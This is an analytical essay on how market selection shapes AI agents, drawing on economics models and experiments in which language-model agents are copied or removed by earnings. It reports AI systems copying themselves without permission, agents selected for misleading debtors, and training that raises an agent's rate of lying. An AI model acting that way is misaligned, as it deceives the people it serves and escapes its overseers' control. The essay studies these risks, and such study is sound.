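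In *Reply to Boudry* (July 2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry argue that even breeding under full human control can go wrong. As systems become more complex, people can judge them only by their behavior, and behavioral tests are bad at finding rare disasters. If an agent does something ruinous in one conversation out of 100,000, a trial of 10,000 conversations has about a 90 percent chance of missing it. An owner who then runs ten million conversations should expect about a hundred such events. Müller and colleagues say that a trade-off between usefulness and controllability makes the danger worse. They also cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without permission, and call for precaution because the worst outcome in the range of expert opinion is the collapse of human society.

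Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, objected that precaution can also do harm. Opposition to nuclear power, for example, led to more burning of fossil fuels and tens of thousands of early deaths from air pollution. He accepted that owners will judge AI systems by their outward behavior, but replied that breeders have always judged animals that way. He also denied that language models deceive in the biological sense. A moth with false eyes on its wings belongs to a lineage that survived because the eyes fooled predators, whereas he wrote that a deployed model's future spread does not depend on whether it deceives anyone.

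That last claim holds for a model that its developer replaces on a fixed schedule, but not for the agents in the market argument. If a lender renews whichever collection agents bring in the most money, and some bring in more because they mislead debtors about the law, the misleading agents' spread depends on successful deception. No agent needs to intend this, any more than the moth does. The process is still domesticated, because the lender makes every copy.

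Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, a letter to the same journal, called the distinction between breeders and ecosystems useful but too vague to base regulation on. They want a repeatable test of when a deployment has become evolvable enough to justify controls. The test would examine both the model and the whole system around it. The distinction would be hard to apply if an owner chose the selection criterion but let software rank the agents, retire the worst and copy the best each night, perhaps with nobody checking the results for months.

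### How much profit an owner can give up

Most of that debate was about whether AI systems might escape their breeders. A breeder who keeps full control but has to earn a living faces a different problem. Commercial chickens now grow so fast that many have trouble walking. No breeder wanted lame birds, but a breeder who refused to select for fast growth would have had trouble selling chicks to farmers who were paid by the pound.

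An owner's freedom to choose an agent for reasons other than profit depends partly on the profit margin. Suppose several firms charge $100 for a service that costs $90 to provide. One firm uses a scrupulous agent, which gives up $4 of profit per sale because it won't push extras on people who don't want them. This firm makes $6 a sale while the others make $10. It can continue this way for years, though it will grow more slowly. If the others cut their price to $93, they still make $3 a sale, but the scrupulous firm has to match them and loses $1. Its owner can change the agent, find customers who will pay extra for honesty, or close. A law against pushing extras would remove this disadvantage, because every firm would then give up the same $4.

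Some owners have much more room than this to pursue goals other than profit. Tom Davidson's *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the paper by Kulveit and colleagues, observes that a few AI companies and two countries, the United States and China, dominate the field. If the companies can make AI systems do what they intend, Davidson sees no obvious reason why the few dozen people in charge should compete so hard that they lose control. They would have truthful AI advisers to warn them, governments could regulate the companies, and rivals who deal with each other repeatedly can sustain cooperation by punishing whoever breaks a deal. He asks for a concrete account of how strong the pressure to "compete viciously" would be compared with the leaders' interest in keeping their power.

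Davidson then makes the best case he can for the other side. He imagines about 20 leading developers across several rival blocs, and hundreds of firms that fine-tune and market AI products. In this scenario, sellers offer agents that flatter and manipulate people into using them more. Owners with scruples deploy less AI and found fewer companies, so their share of the economy shrinks. Countries can't verify each other's promises, because checking would mean opening their training data and code to a rival. Davidson finds this case more convincing than he had expected, but still thinks events on that scale are unlikely.

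He is skeptical that all humans could lose power, and that skepticism applies only partly to profit. A handful of executives might keep firm control of their companies and still choose the agents that earn the most. His point about the small number of competitors also applies mainly to the firms that develop the underlying models. The owners in the market argument are more often the many shops, lenders and insurers that deploy agents, often with thin margins.

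Developers may therefore have most of the freedom to put other goals ahead of profit. If a few of them refuse to let their models lie to customers, every shop that depends on those models works under the same limit, so none of them loses business to another because of it. The limit lasts only until a good model without it is available. A competing developer could offer one, or a firm could retrain a model with public weights to remove the limit.

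This freedom is hardest to use when customers love a model because of its fault. OpenAI faced a similar problem in 2025, when it released an update to GPT-4o after encouraging results with users, then soon withdrew it because it was too flattering.

Other evidence suggests that developers do yield to competitive pressure. Since April 2025, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for severe risks, has allowed the company to adjust its safety requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The policy attaches conditions, including a public announcement, but it makes OpenAI's caution depend partly on what its rivals do. Hendrycks, quoted in *The Selfish Machine*, describes a longer trend in which developers moved over a few decades from programs whose reasoning they could follow to neural networks whose abilities they can hardly predict. The networks worked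 better, and a company that had insisted on understanding its products would have fallen far behind.

On this evidence, an owner with a strong market position may be able to refuse a bad agent for a while, but a small firm with many rivals often can't unless its customers or the law support the refusal. The amount of support needed is partly a mathematical question.

### When one mistake can end a lineage

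*Alignment by Socialization* (Thomas Brennan, Andrew Lo and Chaoyi Zhao, November 2026) models an agent that must choose between completing its task and obeying a rule of conduct when the two conflict. A lineage is the agent and all its copies. The environment rewards completing the task in 80 percent of generations and obeying the rule in the other 20 percent. All copies in a generation face the same conditions. Those that take the rewarded action leave a fixed number of copies, and the others leave none.

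For example, a lender might use AI agents to collect debts. In most quarters, harsh agents collect more, and the lender drops the lenient ones. In one quarter out of five, on average, a regulator shuts off every agent that has been harsh.

A single copy is most likely to survive the next quarter if it is always harsh, since that works 80 percent of the time. But a lineage whose copies are all always harsh dies out at the first crackdown. A lineage grows fastest in the long run if its copies take the harsh task action 80 percent of the time and the conduct action 20 percent of the time, even though each copy then has only a 68 percent chance of surviving a given quarter (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2).

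The reason is that growth multiplies from one generation to the next. Let q be the fraction of generations that reward the task, p the fraction of copies that do it, and m the number of copies that each successful agent leaves. The population is multiplied by mp in a task generation and by m(1 − p) in a conduct generation, so its average logarithmic growth is:

log m + q log p + (1 − q) log(1 − p)

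This is greatest when p equals q. For any other p, the growth lost per generation is q log(q/p) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/(1 − p)), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. The program that bet 60 percent on heads won the coin-tossing game for the same reason.

Suppose each lineage starts with 100 copies, each successful copy leaves two, and ten generations include eight that reward the task and two that reward conduct:

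| Share of copies doing the task | Copies after ten generations |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0 |
| 95% | 170 |
| 80% | 687 |
| 50% | 100 |

The lineage that always does the task has about an 11 percent chance of going ten generations without a conduct generation, in which case it grows to 102,400 copies. That chance makes its average size across all possible histories the largest of the four. An observer who looked only at current market leaders might therefore see mostly lineages that had been lucky so far.

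If selection works like this, it can preserve conduct that costs money in most periods, but only if each copy inherits the mixture. If some copies were always harsh and others always lenient, selection would eliminate the lenient ones in the first ordinary quarter and the harsh ones in the next crackdown. An owner who drops every agent that earned nothing last quarter would remove the reserve the business will need later.

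Brennan and colleagues note that the result depends on assuming shared conditions, all-or-nothing outcomes, and exact population shares. Changing the first assumption can reverse the result. If each agent served a different customer, and a fifth of customers punished misconduct, about 80 percent of task-only agents would survive each generation, compared with only 68 percent of agents following the mixture. The task-only lineage would win, and the owner would treat the lost customers as a business expense.

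Softer penalties can have the same effect. Suppose the odds are the same, but agents that take the wrong action leave some copies instead of none. Once they leave at least a quarter as many as agents that take the right action, always doing the task gives the fastest growth. So an occasional penalty that removes half of an owner's deployed agents would not keep any good conduct in the population, but the threat of losing nearly all of them would. The law can therefore matter a great deal, as can customers who leave together after a scandal.

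The paper also examines how an agent could come to make the right trade-off when nobody knows the environment's frequencies in advance. A task-only agent does best in a sandbox, a test environment that rewards only completed tasks, but fails once conduct counts. Giving conduct a fixed weight against the task helps only up to a point, because as the task's value rises, the agent becomes almost certain to choose it, even in situations where people never reward that choice. A collection agent with a fixed dislike of lying might be honest about a $50 debt but lie about one for $50,000.

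A third kind of agent learns from experience by counting which actions people reward in each situation and shifting its behavior accordingly, a process the paper calls socialization. With enough experience, it settles on the trade-offs its environment rewards. Suppose it starts with one imaginary reward for each action, then sees people reward honesty 100 times and never reward lying. If it acts in proportion to its counts, it lies about 1 percent of the time.

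Later training can undo this. After ten rounds in a sandbox that rewards lying, the same agent lies about 10 percent of the time, and after 100 rounds it lies half the time. An agent with 1,000 honest experiences would need 1,000 such rounds to reach the same point. Deeper socialization takes longer to reverse, but violations increase well before the agent's main habit changes. An agent that forgets old experience is also easier to make dishonest. Later training can't weaken an outright prohibition, so a prohibition is the better choice where one violation could end a deployment. But if the prohibition is mistaken, the agent can't learn that it is. The paper tests the learning results on small neural networks and doesn't claim that deployed language models work the same way.

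An owner's A/B test can easily become a sandbox of this kind. A two-week test that counts only sales rewards completed tasks, while the complaints and lawsuits arrive months after the owner has copied the winner. Brennan and colleagues consider the environment part of the alignment problem, because a badly designed one can socialize an agent toward bad behavior as effectively as a good one teaches good behavior. Owners shape the environment through what they measure, customers through what they tolerate, and courts and regulators through how often they catch misconduct. In the debt-collection example, if the regulator cracked down in one quarter out of fifty instead of one in five, the fastest-growing lineage would be lenient only 2 percent of the time.

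## The case that selection on profit does not produce profit maximizers

Even an owner who cares only about profit may not end up with agents that maximize it. The traits that spread may only correlate with profit, as Mallen and Shlegeris argued about the training of models, and there are older examples in ordinary business.

In economics textbooks, a firm that wants the most profit lowers its price until the revenue from one more sale just covers the cost of making it. Real companies almost always set prices by adding a markup to their cost, partly because they don't know how many more units a lower price would sell. Suppose a shop pays $10 for an item, adds 50 percent, and sells 100 items a day minus four for each dollar of the price. At $15 it sells 40 and makes $200, but at $17.50 it would sell 30 and make $225. If demand then rises by 40 items a day at every price, the shop could make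 $625 by charging $22.50, the best price, but the markup rule still sets the price at $15, which makes $400.

Alchian argued that firms copy whatever successful firms seem to have in common, and he counted conventional markups among the habits that spread this way. He noted that a race has a winner "even if all the competitors loaf." Similarly, a rule can be copied without maximizing profit, as long as it worked better than the rules actual rivals used.

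Alchian also doubted that trial and error would lead a firm to maximum profit. He compared the firm to a nearsighted grasshopper on a mound of rocks, which can crawl to the top of its own rock but might have to climb down or jump to get any higher. Similarly, an owner who changes one line of a system prompt at a time, and keeps only the changes that raise earnings, will never find the best agent if it requires combining two changes that each lose money alone. And if the market shifts between trials, the owner can't tell whether last month's change helped. Alchian thought a firm in that position could tell a tolerable result from an intolerable one, but little more.

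Firms can survive without maximizing profit. From 1945 to the end of the century, the world's airlines made total net profits of $36 billion, or 0.8 percent of revenue, and in the following decade they lost $49 billion. The thin margins are weak evidence that airlines failed to maximize profit, since hard competition would leave even a perfect maximizer with hardly any. The losses are better evidence, because they show that an industry can lose money for ten years if someone keeps funding it, an exception Friedman had allowed for.

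Bankruptcy may also matter less than Alchian and Friedman supposed. *Competition and Anomalies Redux* (2026), a study of American car dealers, found that competition led dealers to choose better contracts. The estimated effect was almost the same for dealers that stayed in business throughout (0.184) as for all dealers (0.176). So competition improved the survivors' decisions, and the study found no sign that it worked by removing dealers that chose badly. An AI agent that doesn't know about the competition can't respond by trying harder, so its owner would have to do that for it.

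Owners may also misjudge what is profitable. The essay *Against Money Maximalism* suggests, only as an impression, that large companies pay workers too little even from the standpoint of profit, because low wages save money immediately, while the cost of replacing people who quit comes later. An owner makes the same mistake by ending an A/B test of model variants before complaints arrive.

### Maximizing dividends and going bankrupt

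In *Profit Maximization and the Market Selection Hypothesis*, Dutta and Radner (1999) reached the opposite conclusion to Friedman's. They proved that, in their model, a profit-maximizing firm is certain to fail, while some firms that don't maximize profit can last forever.

In Dutta and Radner's model, a firm starts with some cash and fails when the cash runs out. Its earnings vary at random around an average, and its manager decides how much to pay investors and when. Profit means the expected total of these payouts, with later ones discounted at the market rate of interest. Dutta and Radner rejected earnings as the measure of profit because a firm that maximized earnings would never pay its investors anything.

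The best policy is to cap the firm's cash. A dollar kept in the firm insures it against a run of losses, but the more cash the firm already has, the less another dollar adds. At some level, which Dutta and Radner call b*, one more dollar adds exactly a dollar to the expected value of future payouts, and the manager should pay out everything above that. Each time the firm's cash reaches b*, there is some chance that a run of losses will use it all up before it returns to b*. If that chance were 1 percent, the firm would have less than a 1 percent chance of returning to b* 500 times.

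A manager who always pays out less than the firm earns on average can escape this. If average earnings are m a year, payouts are w, starting cash is y and the variance of a year's earnings is s, then for m greater than w:

chance of never failing = 1 − e^(−2(m − w)y/s)

A firm might earn $1 million a year on average, with a standard deviation of $2 million, and pay out $500,000 a year. It would have a 63 percent chance of lasting forever if it started with $4 million, and an 86 percent chance if it started with $8 million.

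Dutta and Radner show that investors would refuse to fund such a cautious firm only if the most productive firms could absorb all the capital on offer. If productivity varies enough between firms, the going rate of return is lower than the best firms could pay, and their managers can match it without maximizing profit. When new firms enter in every period, the long-lived firms accumulate while the maximizers keep failing, so the proportion of maximizers falls toward zero.

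The proof assumes that every course of action carries some risk, that returns diminish as a firm's capital grows, and that a firm with no cash left can't raise more. Dutta and Radner argue that the result would be much the same if firms could refinance at a high cost that rose with each rescue. They leave open the question of takeovers, since a raider might remove a manager who hoarded cash.

This result matters less for AI agents than it seems to, because the survivors differ from the maximizers mainly in how much cash they keep. Dutta and Radner construct one survivor that earns its money exactly as a maximizer would, until the point where the maximizer would have failed. The only difference until then is that the manager leaves his own share of the payouts in the firm, so the two firms could use identical AI sales agents.

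The theorem also has an exception: if anyone can copy the most productive firm instantly and without limit, investors fund only maximizers. With any delay, the original result holds. Software seems to fit the exception because an owner can copy an agent almost instantly, but a rival can't copy that owner's customers, data or reputation nearly as fast.

### A favorable bet and how to lose it

Maximizing expected profit can be a bad rule for surviving, as a simple bet shows. A player may stake any part of their money on a coin that lands heads 60 percent of the time, and a win pays as much as the stake. Each dollar staked gains 20 cents on average, so a player who wants the highest expected wealth stakes everything on every toss. Expected wealth then grows by a factor of 1.2 a round, or about 6.2 over ten rounds. But a single loss leaves the player with nothing, so only about one player in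 165 (a probability of 0.6^10) still has money after ten rounds, with 1,024 times the starting sum.

If the player stakes a fraction f, a win multiplies the money by 1 + f and a loss multiplies it by 1 − f. Average logarithmic growth per round is therefore:

0.6 log(1 + f) + 0.4 log(1 − f)

This is greatest when f is 0.2. For a chance p of winning an even-money bet, the best fraction is 2p − 1, known as the Kelly rule after John Kelly of Bell Labs. A player who stakes a fifth has an expected gain of 4 percent a round, and the money typically grows by about 2 percent. Starting with $100:

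| Share staked each round | Average after ten rounds | Median after ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $122 | $116 |
| 20% | $148 | $122 |
| 40% | $216 | $98 |
| 60% | $311 | $43 |
| 100% | $619 | $0 |

People are bad at this game. Haghani and Dewey (2017), in *Rational Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, gave 61 people, mostly finance students and young professionals, $25 each and half an hour to bet on this coin, with winnings capped at $250. Although the players were told the odds, 28 percent went bust, and 18 players staked everything on a single flip. Without the cap, a player who staked a fifth of their money on each of 300 flips would have ended with an expected $3.2 million but a median of $10,504.

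Markets select for growth in the same way. In Blume and Easley's 1992 model, traders win by growing their share of wealth rather than by maximizing expected profit, so a trader can be rational in the economists' sense and still lose everything. Traders who act on worthless information can earn higher expected returns than rational ones, but those returns don't indicate whether they will survive (Blume and Easley 2008, *Market Selection and Asset Pricing*). *Markets with Heterogeneous Agents* (2025), which extends this work to traders who learn, concludes that any reasonable long-run rule must avoid investments that could bankrupt the trader in one step.

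Language models don't bet much better than Haghani and Dewey's players. In *KellyBench* (2026), a betting test for AI agents, nearly every model discussed the Kelly rule in its reasoning, but many then staked flat amounts or round numbers. Kimi K2.5 wrote a correct function for a cautious version of the rule but never got it to run, and finished by accidentally staking 98 percent of its remaining money on one football match. *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?* (2025) compared six models when each bet was fixed at $10 and when they could choose any stake from $5 to $100. Depending on the model, they went bankrupt in 0 to 3.1 percent of runs with fixed bets and in 5 to 72 percent when they chose their stakes.

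These agents handle risk so differently that selection has a lot of variation to act on. If each had to fund itself from its own winnings, those that avoid ruin would survive, and they would pass up some of the bets with the highest expected profit. Some lenient debt collectors persist in Brennan, Lo and Zhao's lineages for the same reason.

### When growth changes prices

Selection could also fail because success changes what is profitable. *Optimality and Natural Selection in Markets* (Blume and Easley, 2002) models firms that can't borrow and must buy next year's supplies out of this year's revenue. In the model, doubling a firm's supplies doubles its output, and everyone foresees prices correctly. If two firms have equally patient owners and one keeps earning a higher return, the other's share of all capital shrinks to nothing. Under these conditions only profit maximizers persist, as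 Friedman expected.

The condition about patience matters because a business with less profitable agents can grow faster if its owner reinvests more. Suppose one owner's agents turn each dollar into $1.10 a year, and the owner reinvests 93 percent of that. Another owner's agents turn each dollar into only $1.08, but this owner reinvests 97 percent. The first business grows by 2.3 percent a year and the second by almost 4.8 percent. If they start with equal capital, the second has about three-quarters of the total after fifty years.

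Even if every owner is equally patient, the economy may never settle down. In one of Blume and Easley's examples, two firms make goods that customers want together, say nuts and bolts. If the nut maker grows too large, nuts pile up and their price collapses, so the nut maker loses money and the bolt maker prospers until bolts pile up in turn. When customers have little use for one good without the other, these swings don't die out. With the setting from one of their illustrations, a nut maker that starts with half the capital has 61 percent in the next period, then 39, 84 and 36. Both firms maximize profit throughout, given the money they have, yet the economy never produces the best mix of goods.

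In another example, with four firms, two specialists could together outproduce two less efficient rivals, whatever mix of goods customers wanted. But when customers need the goods in nearly fixed proportions, price swings wipe out both specialists and leave only the inefficient firms. In simulations, a newcomer with one of the specialists' superior methods lost all its money even if it began with a third of the capital. If the specialists merged, a single owner would decide how to divide money between them, and the inefficient firms would disappear.

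Outside investors don't necessarily correct this. Suppose some of them are too optimistic about a company and bid up its stock. Sensible investors may respond by spending more now and saving less, which is reasonable but leaves them with a shrinking share of wealth. The optimists can then go on funding a company that doesn't maximize profit. Blume and Easley conclude that the argument that selection produces profit maximizers is even weaker with capital markets of this kind than without them.

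### Niches and cooperation

Biologists call selection frequency-dependent when a variant's success depends on how common it is. Selection among bargaining agents would probably work this way. Suppose agents meet in pairs to divide $10. Two accommodating agents take $5 each. A tough agent gets $8 from an accommodating one, and two tough agents deadlock and get nothing. When nearly everyone is accommodating, a tough agent averages almost $8 while the others average about $5, so owners copy it. But as tough agents spread, they meet each other more often, and once they make up 60 percent of the population, both kinds earn $3.20 on average and selection stops.

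Every owner in this example copied the better earner, and average earnings fell from $5 to $3.20. This doesn't contradict the simple form of Fisher's theorem, which assumes that each variant's fitness stays the same. *Persistence of Bounded Rationality in Financial Markets* (2026) describes a similar process among traders. Less rational traders can persist or vanish, depending on how they and more rational traders affect each other's returns and on the difference in the frictions the two groups face.

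Millidge used frequency dependence to explain why no super-plankton has taken over the ocean. Once a species does very well, others gain by specializing against it. An organism also can't spend the same energy on two abilities, and the returns to any single ability diminish. Each successful species also creates niches for new ones, as trees do for nesting birds and the fungi that rot dead wood.

If persuasive sales agents became common, customers might send shopping agents that ignore persuasion, and a plain, cheap sales agent might then earn more than a charming one. The most profitable behavior depends partly on what customers and competitors do, so a population of agents has no fixed optimum to evolve toward. A growing market can also support more ways to earn a profit, which is a reason to doubt that one best variant will replace the rest.

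Millidge also argues that cooperation is a strong competitive strategy. It depends on rough equality, repeated dealings, memory, and both sides communicating well and having something to gain from a deal. Many human values exist to prevent cheating, so they also depend on cheating being possible.

Millidge lists several reasons AI agents might not meet these conditions. One agent could become powerful enough not to need allies, though Millidge notes that being stronger than any single rival is far from being stronger than all of them together. If agents could read each other's internal workings, deception might become impossible, and the values that guard against it would have no purpose. Agents might merge instead of trading, and two agents that each cared about a single thing would have less to trade than people, who want many things. But AI systems may also communicate faster than people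 and remember betrayals longer, which could help them cooperate. A commenter on the transcript replied that machines might trust and ally with one another but not with people.

Millidge's argument about cooperation is an objection to the idea that competition produces only ruthless agents. It is a weaker objection to the claim that selection on profit produces profit maximizers, because that claim predicts agents that cooperate because it is profitable. Two sellers' agents could even cooperate to keep prices high.

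### How much of this the argument can absorb

A defender can concede most of these results, because the argument needs only a strong movement toward higher earnings. The shop with the markup rule made $200 a day out of a possible $225. If selection brought a population of debt-collection agents that close to maximum profit, the remaining gap would make little difference to debtors. Alchian's prediction about wages and labor also didn't depend on firms reaching maximum profit.

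The bargaining agents are a harder objection to answer, because their average profit fell. The defender's claim is strongest where an agent's earnings depend little on what other agents do, as when it cuts the cost of processing invoices, and weakest where agents mostly take money from each other. But even among the bargainers, 60 percent of the agents ended up tough in a population that had started out accommodating. Selection on profit can therefore displace a human heuristic without making owners richer. Whether any single agent comes to aim at profit is a separate question.

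The betting results assume a single player with one bankroll. An owner of many copies is better off because it can pool their money. Suppose an owner divides a budget equally among 1,000 agents, each agent stakes its whole share on a separate coin, and the owner then pools the money and divides it again. About 600 agents win each round, so the total grows by about 20 percent on average, and usually by 14 to 26 percent. Over ten rounds, the owner's money grows about sixfold, while a lone player who stakes everything each round is almost certain to be ruined. The owner can therefore choose agents by expected profit alone and let about 400 of them fail every round. An owner who runs several kinds of agent can also move money between them before prices turn, as Blume and Easley's merged specialists could.

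Pooling works only if the agents fail independently. If all 1,000 bet on the same coin, the owner's chance of having any money after ten rounds is again 0.6 percent. Copies of one model with the same prompt are likely to make the same mistake in the same week, such as misstating the law on refunds to every customer who asks.

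## Experiments that select language-model agents by performance or earnings

Copies of a model tend to behave alike when given the same prompt, but can behave quite differently when given different prompts. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) used this effect to test whether selection can change a population of agents that have no information about the selection.

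### A market in arithmetic

Each run had 20 agents, all using Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, and lasted 25 rounds. In each round, every agent received the same problem, such as (60494 × 65125) − (15306 × 43936), and the five-digit numbers changed between rounds. The agents differed only in their system prompts, which began as reworded versions of one instruction to answer arithmetic questions. They had no memory of earlier rounds. Nobody told them how they earned money, whether their answers were right, or that they could go bankrupt.

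Every agent started with 1,000 units of currency and received 100 for each answer, right or wrong. Under the accuracy rule, a wrong answer cost 500. Under the token rule, wrong answers cost nothing, but the agent paid 1 unit for each token it wrote (a short piece of text, often a word or part of one). An agent whose balance fell below zero went bankrupt and left the population. To replace it, the program randomly picked one of the five survivors with the highest profit per round and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 rewrite that agent's prompt "with variation". The rewriting instruction didn't mention the market either.

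At first, the agents lost money quickly under both rules. They got 37 percent of the first answers right, so under the accuracy rule they lost about 215 units each on average. Under the token rule they wrote 309 tokens each and lost 209 units. At that rate their money would run out in about five rounds. To break even, an agent had to be right 80 percent of the time under the accuracy rule, or write no more than 100 tokens under the token rule.

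Pilgrim and colleagues ran each market ten times, along with ten "neutral" runs that had no money in them. The averages were:

| Condition | Accuracy, first and last round | Tokens per answer, first and last round | Founding agents with descendants at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy rule | 37% → 94% | 312 → 443 | 5.1 of 20 |
| Token rule | 37% → 10% | 309 → 160 | 1.3 of 20 |
| Neutral | 38% → 67% | 310 → 383 | 6.7 of 20 |

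Earnings rose under both rules. By the last round, the average agent under the accuracy rule was making about 70 units a round, while the average loss under the token rule had shrunk from 209 to 60. An agent that loses 60 a round can keep running on its starting balance for more than 16 rounds, much as unprofitable airlines kept flying on investors' money, so 25 rounds were too few to remove every unprofitable agent.

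The more surprising result is that accuracy fell under the token rule, even though that rule did not reward or penalize accuracy. The model multiplies large numbers more reliably when it writes out the steps, which uses more tokens, so the terse agents that survived were usually wrong. Across all 1,751 agents, the correlation between accuracy and token use was 0.82. It was similar in all three conditions (0.78 to 0.82), so it comes from the model and not from the market. Accuracy was therefore a correlated trait, and biologists have a formula for how far selection on one trait changes another.

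The neutral runs estimate how much rewriting changes the population without any selection. A language model that rewrites prompts may tend to make certain changes, such as adding advice to work carefully, and these could build up even if no agent has an advantage. In each round of the neutral runs, the program removed two agents at random and replaced them with rewritten copies of other randomly chosen agents. In the markets, an average of 0.74 agents a round went bankrupt under the accuracy rule and 1.99 under the token rule. The neutral runs estimate the last term of Price's equation, which is the average change during copying.

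Accuracy in the neutral runs rose from 38 to 67 percent. Ten runs were too few to distinguish this from chance, but Pilgrim and colleagues don't rule out that rewriting tends to produce longer working. If the drift is real, about half of the improvement under the accuracy rule would have happened without selection. Final accuracy under that rule was still significantly higher than in the neutral runs, but token use was not. The token rule gives stronger evidence of selection, because any such drift would have opposed it. Agents under the token rule ended up writing 223 fewer tokens than the neutral ones, and their accuracy was 57 points lower.

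An earlier experiment by Aron Vallinder and Edward Hughes had no comparison of this kind. In each generation of a donation game, they kept the better-performing half of the agents and let new agents take advice from the survivors. According to Pilgrim and colleagues, cooperation rose among agents built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and fell among those built on GPT-4o, but the design could not rule out that these changes came partly from how the models changed strategies between generations.

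Ancestry also shows that selection was strong under the token rule. In eight of that rule's ten runs, all 20 final agents descended from a single founder, which never happened in the runs without selection. The largest family made up 93 percent of the final agents on average, compared with 47 percent under the accuracy rule and 32 percent without selection.

The agents inherit prompts written in ordinary English, so anyone can read what evolved. Prompts from late rounds under the accuracy rule include "Double-check your calculations" and "you think out loud". Under the token rule, agents inherited lines such as "You are a silent calculator" and "Silence is mandatory". An auditor who searched these prompts for a plan to take customers' money for bad answers would find only instructions to be brief, just as the economist in Alchian's example learned nothing useful from interviewing businessmen.

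Pilgrim and colleagues admit that their design is "akin to an evolutionary algorithm with an economic fitness function", and engineers already use such algorithms to search for better prompts. A critic would be partly right to say that the researchers built in the result, because they wrote the replacement rule and chose arithmetic already knowing that accuracy and token use go together. Boudry could also fairly call the experiment domestication, but owners in the market argument also set the criterion and control the copying. The experiment tests whether the agents have to know the criterion, and in this market they did not have to.

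How far the result extends is much less clear, because the experiment used one model and one kind of problem, and the agents never traded or spoke with each other. The researchers also adjusted some settings in a pilot, including the population size and the rewriting instruction. Few customers would keep paying for arithmetic that is wrong nine times out of ten. Pilgrim and colleagues point out that most real systems limit or charge for tokens, and that in some fields nobody checks the work. Summarizing long contracts might be such a field, if buyers never read the contracts.

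### Users who copy better-paid users

*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) simulates 512 users who each choose an AI assistant and copy the choices of users who earn more. Unlike in the arithmetic market, an agent's income depends on what the other agents do.

A user chooses one of three models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite or GPT-5.4 Mini) and one of two attitudes, collective or selfish. Before users chose, the researchers had each model write 512 strategies for each attitude in each of three games, using instructions such as "altruistic" or "opportunistic", and turn the strategies into code. The models were given the rules and payoffs of the games, but their instructions did not mention that users would later compare earnings and switch.

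The simplest of the three is a public goods game. Each player has one unit per round and either keeps it or contributes it. Contributions are doubled and divided equally among all players, so everyone gets 2 if all contribute and 1 if nobody does. A player who contributes a unit gets back 0.5 in a group of four but about 0.03 in a group of 64, so keeping the unit is far more tempting in the larger group. The second is a collective risk game, in which everyone receives a benefit if at least half the group contributes toward preventing a disaster. In the third, players harvest a common resource, such as a forest, that can run out if too many of them take too much.

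After each generation of games, every user looks at one other user at random and copies that user's model and attitude with probability:

1 / (1 + e^(−βd))

Here d is how much more the other user earned, on a scale where earnings run from 0 to 1, and β sets how strongly earnings count. With β at 1, as in the main experiment, a user copies an equally successful user half the time and one who earned 0.1 more about 52.5 percent of the time. Selection is therefore weak in any single encounter, but its effects could accumulate over 2,000 generations. Inheritance was also imprecise, because a user who switched models got a fresh strategy from the new model's set rather than the exact one that had done well.

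Willis and colleagues measured the outcome over the last 100 generations of 100 runs. Welfare is the players' total earnings, on a scale from the worst possible total to the best:

| Game | Group size | Users with a collective attitude | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 4 | 40% | 65% |
| Public goods | 64 | 11% | 4% |
| Collective risk | 4 | 18% | 57% |
| Collective risk | 64 | 9% | 23% |
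| Common resource | 4 | 56% | 91% |
| Common resource | 64 | 19% | 15% |

In the large public goods groups, selection on earnings left players with about 1.04 units a round when they could have had 2, which is close to the lowest earnings the game allows. The tough bargainers in the earlier example spread in the same way and lowered everyone's income. Small public goods groups did better, probably because some happened to consist entirely of cooperators, who earned enough for others to copy them. This supports Millidge's point that cooperation can be a competitive strategy, though it worked much less well in the collective risk game.

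Stronger selection usually made users with the collective attitude rarer. With β at 4, only 4 percent of users in large public goods groups had that attitude, and welfare fell to 1 percent. But in groups of four sharing a common resource, the proportion of collective users fell from 56 to 12 percent while welfare rose from 91 to 94 percent. Most users there had switched to Gemini with a selfish attitude. In small groups, Gemini's strategies preserved the resource under either attitude, so the word "selfish" in the instructions was a poor guide to the behavior that selection acted on.

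The simulated users could see what others earned, and they had no brand loyalty or switching costs. Willis and colleagues therefore present the results as showing where selection pressure leads, not how soon a real population would get there. The selfish attitude was also available from the start, and selection only made it common.

### An economy that repairs its failures

*Economy of Minds* (Qi, Su and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which agents also go bankrupt. The system is designed to solve problems that are too hard for any single agent. All the agents use the same unchanging model. Each has one prompt for deciding when to act and another for acting, and most can do only part of a job, such as planning a proof or searching company filings.

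At each step, the agents that rate themselves as relevant enter an auction. The highest bidder acts and pays its bid to the agent that acted before it, and the last agent to act collects the reward for the finished task. Agents also pay rent from time to time. The system removes any agent that runs out of money and adds new ones, some of them slightly altered copies of the richest agents and others amended versions of failed ones.

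The system sets each agent's bid permanently when the agent first becomes eligible to act, slightly above the competing bids, so every newcomer is guaranteed one trial. Qi and colleagues prove that the surviving bids still approach the value of acting if payoffs are stable and good newcomers keep arriving. Suppose acting brings in 5 units on average. An agent that bids 6 loses an average of 1 unit each time and eventually goes bankrupt. An agent that bids 4 makes money until a newcomer bidding 4.1 replaces it, then another bids 4.2, until the winning bid is just below 5, without any agent having calculated that value. Qi and colleagues also tried letting language models set the bids, but the fixed rule worked better.

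The results on actual tasks are good but uneven. On a set of competition mathematics problems, agents built on the small model Llama 3.1 8B began at 15.9 percent and reached 57.0 percent in the best run and 43.9 percent on average. A single agent free to solve each problem by itself scored 51.9 percent. On questions about company finances, the score rose from 45 to 60 percent (from 9 to 12 of 20 questions).

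These gains came from selection combined with informed revision. When the researchers switched off the amended versions of failed agents in the finance task, the average score fell from 52.5 to 26.0 percent. When they instead switched off the copying of rich agents, it fell to 33.5 percent. Repairing failed agents thus seems to have mattered at least as much as copying rich ones.

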